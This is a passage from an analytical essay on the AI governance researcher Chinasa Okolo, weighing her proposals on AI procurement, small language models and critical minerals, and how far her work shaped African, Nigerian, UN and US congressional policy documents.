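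She recommends spreading the risk across suppliers from different regions and insisting that their systems work together. This is the argument she left out of her TIME quotation about competition and autonomy. One possible partner is the United Arab Emirates, which she thinks could be a key source of computing power, but she also worries that its growing role could encourage authoritarian rule.

### Learning from other governments

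Okolo wants governments to ask peer countries what they have tried and what went wrong before signing any deal of their own. One of her examples is the choice between small language models, which need less computing power and often do a narrower job, and a large national model sponsored by a company such as OpenAI. She would ask whether the model a peer country chose had made social services easier to deliver or helped the government communicate with minority communities.

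These are good questions, and much more useful than asking whether a country has an AI strategy, but honest answers are hard to get. An official who signed an expensive contract has little reason to call it a failure at a summit, and Okolo said that politicians are usually more focused on finding partners and funding. Shared prices and contract terms would be harder to embellish than a minister's account. The health deals may offer an example of countries learning from one another. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Zimbabwe rejected its agreement with the US over data sharing, and Zambia questioned the terms on offer. It isn't clear that either was following Kenya.

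Okolo said little in the interview about why a small model might be better. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Stronger Together* (2025), which shares a sentence with an essay on Okolo's website, recommends smaller models for places with poor internet connections, little data and many mobile phones. Gebru explained the argument more fully on the podcast. She said older speech recognition programs made mistakes, but OpenAI's Whisper, a large model that both transcribes and translates, sometimes invents whole passages. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into a story about killing people. She contrasted Whisper with the work of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its own language and refused to license the data to an American company.

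Small developers struggle to survive, though. According to Gebru, when Meta announced a translation model covering 200 languages, some investors told African language startups to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Some potential customers told the startups to come back when they covered more languages. A government that wants small local models to exist may therefore have to be the developers' first large customer, which would apply Okolo's advice about buying local products.

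### Minerals as bargaining power

In *Global Majority Countries Must Embed Critical Minerals into AI Governance*, a commentary for the journal Science, Okolo proposes that governments with little money use minerals to bargain. The line she quotes from it on her website calls mineral reserves "leverage points" for improving Global Majority countries' positions in the global AI value chain. AI needs chips, data centres and power equipment, all of which need minerals, so countries that own the deposits could ask for more than royalties.

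Brookings' *How Africa can benefit from the global mineral rush* (2026) supports this, arguing that rising demand lets governments ask for technology and infrastructure. It reports that Africa has 30% of the world's critical mineral reserves but receives only 10% of the revenue. In *Who Really Wins from the US Critical Minerals Drive?* (2026), Latif notes that the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone holds roughly 70% of cobalt reserves, but that most African producers still export raw ore while others refine it and take the profits.

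The argument is weakest on refining. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI's supply chain, finds that the DRC mines most of the world's cobalt but China refines 79% of it. China leads in both mining and refining graphite and rare earths. If the DRC held back its ore, it would hurt Chinese refiners first and American AI companies only later and indirectly. The link to AI is also loose. Amoah, Brown and colleagues argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (2026) that data centres will change mineral demand mainly through power and electrical equipment rather than AI chips. Many other industries buy the same materials, so a mining country can't easily single out AI companies.

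Building refineries at home would strengthen its position, and the African Union's Green Minerals Strategy makes local processing a priority, though Okolo notes that the strategy has not been formally ratified. New mines and processing plants can take decades to start work, according to Dialogue Earth's *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean*, so they would come too late for the AI contracts that governments sign this year. Down To Earth's *Global trade tensions raise strategic value of African minerals, report says* describes viable projects stalling because of unreliable electricity and poor transport.

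The deposits are also unevenly spread. Congolese cobalt gives Kenya no advantage in a negotiation over health data unless the two countries bargain together. Andrews, Bowles and Zhan (2026) see such cooperation as difficult because rich countries dominate many of the international frameworks and producer countries have often put their own interests first. A mining country would probably do better to ask for something narrower that its buyers can deliver, such as a power line that serves both a refinery and a local data centre.

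## Where Okolo's work appears in policy documents

Okolo has helped write three policy documents, and two reports prepared for the US Congress cite her work. The drafting roles show that officials or scientists wanted her expertise, and the citations show that her work was useful for particular points, but neither shows that a government did anything differently because of her. When a document makes one of her arguments without naming her, the argument may have come from her or from someone else who made it. The strongest evidence of influence would be a measure that a government adopted because of something she argued. Her biography mentions the drafting and the citations but no such measure.

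### Three drafting roles

Okolo's CV gives these titles and dates as of January 2025:

| Document | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy | Drafting member | June 2022 to present |
| Nigeria's National AI Strategy | Expert consultant | December 2023 to August 2024 |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert contributing writer | February 2024 to present |

A speaker profile from Harvard Business School's Africa Business Club calls Okolo a consulting expert on the AU strategy and a drafting member for Nigeria's, roughly the reverse of the titles in her CV. The difference could matter, because a consultant may only comment on a text that others write. Okolo doesn't identify any passage as hers in the CV or the biography. Chow writes in TIME that Okolo "contributed passages" but doesn't say which, so there is no good basis for attributing a particular sentence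 to her.

The subject matter of the AU strategy isn't a reliable guide to Okolo's influence on it either. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a handbook chapter by Okolo and the Nigerian lawyer Mubarak Raji, reports that dozens of experts informed the strategy. The strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups: damage to the environment, faults in systems such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Okolo has written about several of these, but so have many other people. She also joined the drafting more than a year before her first Brookings essay on AI governance, so working on the strategy may have influenced her views as much as she influenced it.

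The AU's Executive Council endorsed the strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional agreement. Governments face no penalty for ignoring it, but it has some use as a reference. A paper from the Parliament of South Africa includes a section on the country's alignment with it.

Okolo worked for Nigeria's communications ministry, where her work included evaluating AI research grants. Okolo and Raji class national strategies like Nigeria's as soft law, or guidance without legal force. Binding rules would have to come from parliament, where four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. Okolo and Raji still describe the bills as pending in their 2026 chapter, though its information on individual countries mostly stops in mid-2025. They criticise one of the bills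 for not sorting AI systems by level of risk and for leaving out sustainability and inclusive growth. That bill dates from 2023, so Nigeria's strategy can't have inspired the original text, and the strategy's drafters evidently had no control over what legislators proposed.

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with support from the British government. Okolo was one of 18 authors of the 2024 interim edition, according to Okolo and Raji. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The interim edition has a section on the "global AI divide", a topic close to Okolo's research, but it doesn't identify who wrote each section. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so even a passage that was certainly hers would show only that she had influenced what governments read.

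Okolo and Raji cite the 2024 safety report, among other sources, for the point that AI systems underrepresent the values, cultures and languages of Global Majority countries. Someone counting how often this point appears in prominent documents could therefore easily count Okolo twice.

### The 2023 essay on inclusion

Congress's researchers cited *AI in the Global South* (2023), an essay in which Okolo argued that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America should help make international rules on AI. The essay appeared on 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened.

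Okolo begins by noting that countries in the Global South already use AI. Her examples include detecting cassava disease in East Africa, interpreting fetal ultrasounds in Zambia and identifying at-risk students in Colombia. These countries also bear some of the harm, because foreign companies send them data to label, some of it graphic. Yet most discussion of harm focused on the West. AI law was at an early stage everywhere, so governments in the Global South still had a chance to prevent some of the damage.

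Okolo wanted those governments to write their own strategies and laws, train researchers and teach digital skills in schools. She wanted the countries that dominated the debate to include these governments in roundtables, working groups and advisory bodies, such as those set up by Britain, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. She also asked the White House to deliberately seek their participation as it carried out President Biden's new executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, little more than a year after her request.

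Most of the essay's evidence is about capacity, with little about representation. Only 30.4% of people in rural sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, compared with 98.3% in rural South Asia. The accounting firm PwC estimated that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion, or about 11%, would go to the Global South outside China. These are serious problems that representation on a UN panel would not directly solve.

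Representation matters more for problems that cross borders. Kenya can set a minimum wage for people who label data, but it can't easily make an American company reveal which contractors it uses. If Kenya acts alone, the work may move to a cheaper country. A common rule would help with both problems, and Kenya would want a say in writing it. Okolo's argument would have been stronger if she had started from a case like this. She also doesn't say how many seats countries like Kenya should have, who should choose their representatives, or whether they should be able to block a decision.

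### The fuller argument

In the handbook chapter, Okolo and Raji argue that Global Majority countries should play a significant role from the start, rather than being invited to the sidelines of a meeting or asked to sign a finished agreement. They propose rotating leadership, as in the G7 and G20, and regional working groups "with real decision-making power". They also propose policy hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, clear measures of inclusion, and oversight committees on which these countries are fairly represented.

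One of the chapter's own cases complicates Okolo and Raji's recommendation of early involvement. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but by July 2025 none of them was among its 16 signatories. The text may not have met their needs, or they may not have been ready to accept binding rules.

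The 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, has the opposite problem, with a potential reach of 194 member states but no binding force. It is plausible that governments sign more readily when a text requires little of them, though two examples can't establish this. Okolo and Raji want both broad participation and effective rules, but they don't discuss what to do if one makes the other harder.

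They are more hopeful about meetings that Global Majority countries run themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the AU's 55 member states endorsed a declaration on AI, which came with a proposed $60 billion fund. A declaration like this can help African governments agree on a position before they negotiate with others, but it can't impose duties on a company in California or Beijing.

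The chapter also proposes that Global Majority governments pay for much of the change, including travel to meetings and local policy research. It suggests issuing "AI development bonds" to fund research and development, but doesn't say what income would repay investors. Richer countries could cover poorer countries' travel costs for far less than $60 billion, which would probably increase attendance more in the short run.

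### Two citations in Washington

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, cites Okolo's 2023 essay once in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the analyst Laurie Harris dated 4 June 2025. Footnote 129 lists the essay as one of three sources for the statement that the UN and some academic and nonprofit groups "have called for more inclusive discussions of AI governance" with the Global South. The other two are a 2024 report by the UN's AI advisory body and a journal article by Adebola Folorunso and colleagues on AI policy in developing countries.

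This is accurate and fair to Okolo but makes little use of her work. Harris reports that people have made the demand but doesn't say whether they are right or give Okolo's reasons. The sentence doesn't depend on her work, because the UN report alone supports its main claim.

The demand is also absent from the report's options for Congress. In the part on international cooperation, Harris suggests that lawmakers consider working with "like-minded countries" and mentions the G7 agreement to cooperate on AI. None of the options would give Global South countries a larger role in making rules. The closest the report comes is a passing reference to an earlier House resolution calling for a regional AI strategy in the Americas, and Harris doesn't connect it with Okolo.

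Okolo's biography describes the two reports that cite her as "prominent congressional reports". That description is reasonable for the House report, which members of Congress produced, but the Congressional Research Service report is a briefing for members and doesn't require their agreement.

The House's bipartisan AI task force published its report on 17 December 2024, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). On page 93, the report cites Okolo and Tano's essay *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (2024). The essay is about data workers, so the citation probably supports a point about their work and has little to do with international rule-making.

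Okolo and her co-author Marie Tano, then a fellow at Stanford, cite TIME's finding that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour to label material for ChatGPT's content filters. The workers read 150 to 250 passages of graphic text in a nine-hour shift. In their essay, Okolo and Tano ask the United States to update its labour and privacy laws, and American companies to follow American standards on wages and conditions when they send the work abroad. Companies might hire fewer Kenyans if they had to pay full American wages, which would be a loss because, as Okolo and Tano say, many African economies can't provide full employment. But their example of Karya, an Indian organisation that pays rural workers 20 times the minimum wage for data work, suggests that companies could pay much more than they often do.

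The House report dates the essay to 2023, but Brookings published it on 24 October 2024, less than eight weeks before the task force finished a year's work. It is therefore unlikely to have shaped the report much. More likely, someone found it while looking for a source for a point the task force already wanted to make.

### Testimony and other kinds of advice

Okolo does not appear to have testified before a legislature. Her CV and press page list no testimony. The late 2025 entries on her *Talks* page include a keynote for a policy hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a roundtable at the European University Institute in Florence, but no hearing.

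Testimony is a formal statement to lawmakers, usually at a public hearing, and is recorded with its date, committee and witness. For example, Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Brookings centre where Okolo was a fellow, addressed a House subcommittee on the future of AI on 17 September 2025 (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*).

Okolo's documented work for governments is closer to consultation. Nigeria's ministry and the AU asked her to help with a text, and she has been a member of the US technology policy committee of the ACM, a computing society, since 2022. Advice can be less formal and harder to trace. Tech Policy Press says that she advises "numerous multilateral institutions, national governments, corporations, and nonprofits" but names none of them. She later warned about company influence on national strategies, though advising a company is different from helping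 it to lobby. Her comments to reporters differ from both consultation and advice because no official has to read them.

Testifying wouldn't have guaranteed Okolo any influence. A Congressional Research Service report has a full paragraph on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. The paragraph includes the objection that licences might keep out startups. Two years after the hearing, Congress had still passed no broad AI law. Private advice can sometimes achieve more, but outsiders would need drafts, emails or an official's account to know whether it had.

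### Others who made the same demand

Many people were calling for a larger role for the Global South around the same time as Okolo. Sumaya Nur Adan did so in a 2023 piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. She and Okolo then wrote a 2024 Oxford paper on the subject with ten co-authors. In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment argued that others often treat the Global South as a market of users instead of an equal partner in creating and governing AI.

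The UN's advisory body on AI offered better evidence than Okolo had that AI governance initiatives leave out much of the Global South. In September 2024, it reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major initiatives outside the UN. A diplomat could use this figure to argue for broader membership without knowing of Okolo.

African institutions have reached similar conclusions. The Global Center on AI Governance, founded in South Africa in 2024, also set out to give the Global Majority a central place in AI governance. It has since worked on an index of responsible AI, a Global South network on trustworthy AI and training for African data protection authorities. Mulenga (2025) reported in *African Parliament advocates for ethical AI governance* that the Pan-African Parliament was lobbying in July 2025 for AI laws that would promote human rights and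 inclusion.

Okolo's work and policy documents can make similar points without either copying the other. Anyone can see from AI summit attendance who is missing, and people who work on the subject read and write papers together. Similar points about data workers could also arise without copying. Ten months before Okolo and Tano's essay, the United Nations (2023) complained on one of its pages that data workers received little concern, although journalists had covered Okolo's work on the subject as early as 2021.

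Okolo's influence would be easier to trace through one of her more unusual proposals than through a general call for inclusion, which could have come from many sources. If a government testing body began using the West African school-leaving exam to compare AI models, as she suggested in 2025, she would be an obvious person to credit.

In September 2024, the UN adopted something resembling Okolo's 2023 demand. The General Assembly committed itself to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and called for one developed and one developing country to lead the preparations together. Okolo has a slight connection to this process through a short fellowship in February and March 2023, when she researched African AI regulation for a submission to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that contains these commitments. But many organisations made submissions, and the UN routinely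 pairs a developed with a developing country to lead negotiations, so it could have chosen this arrangement without Okolo's essay.
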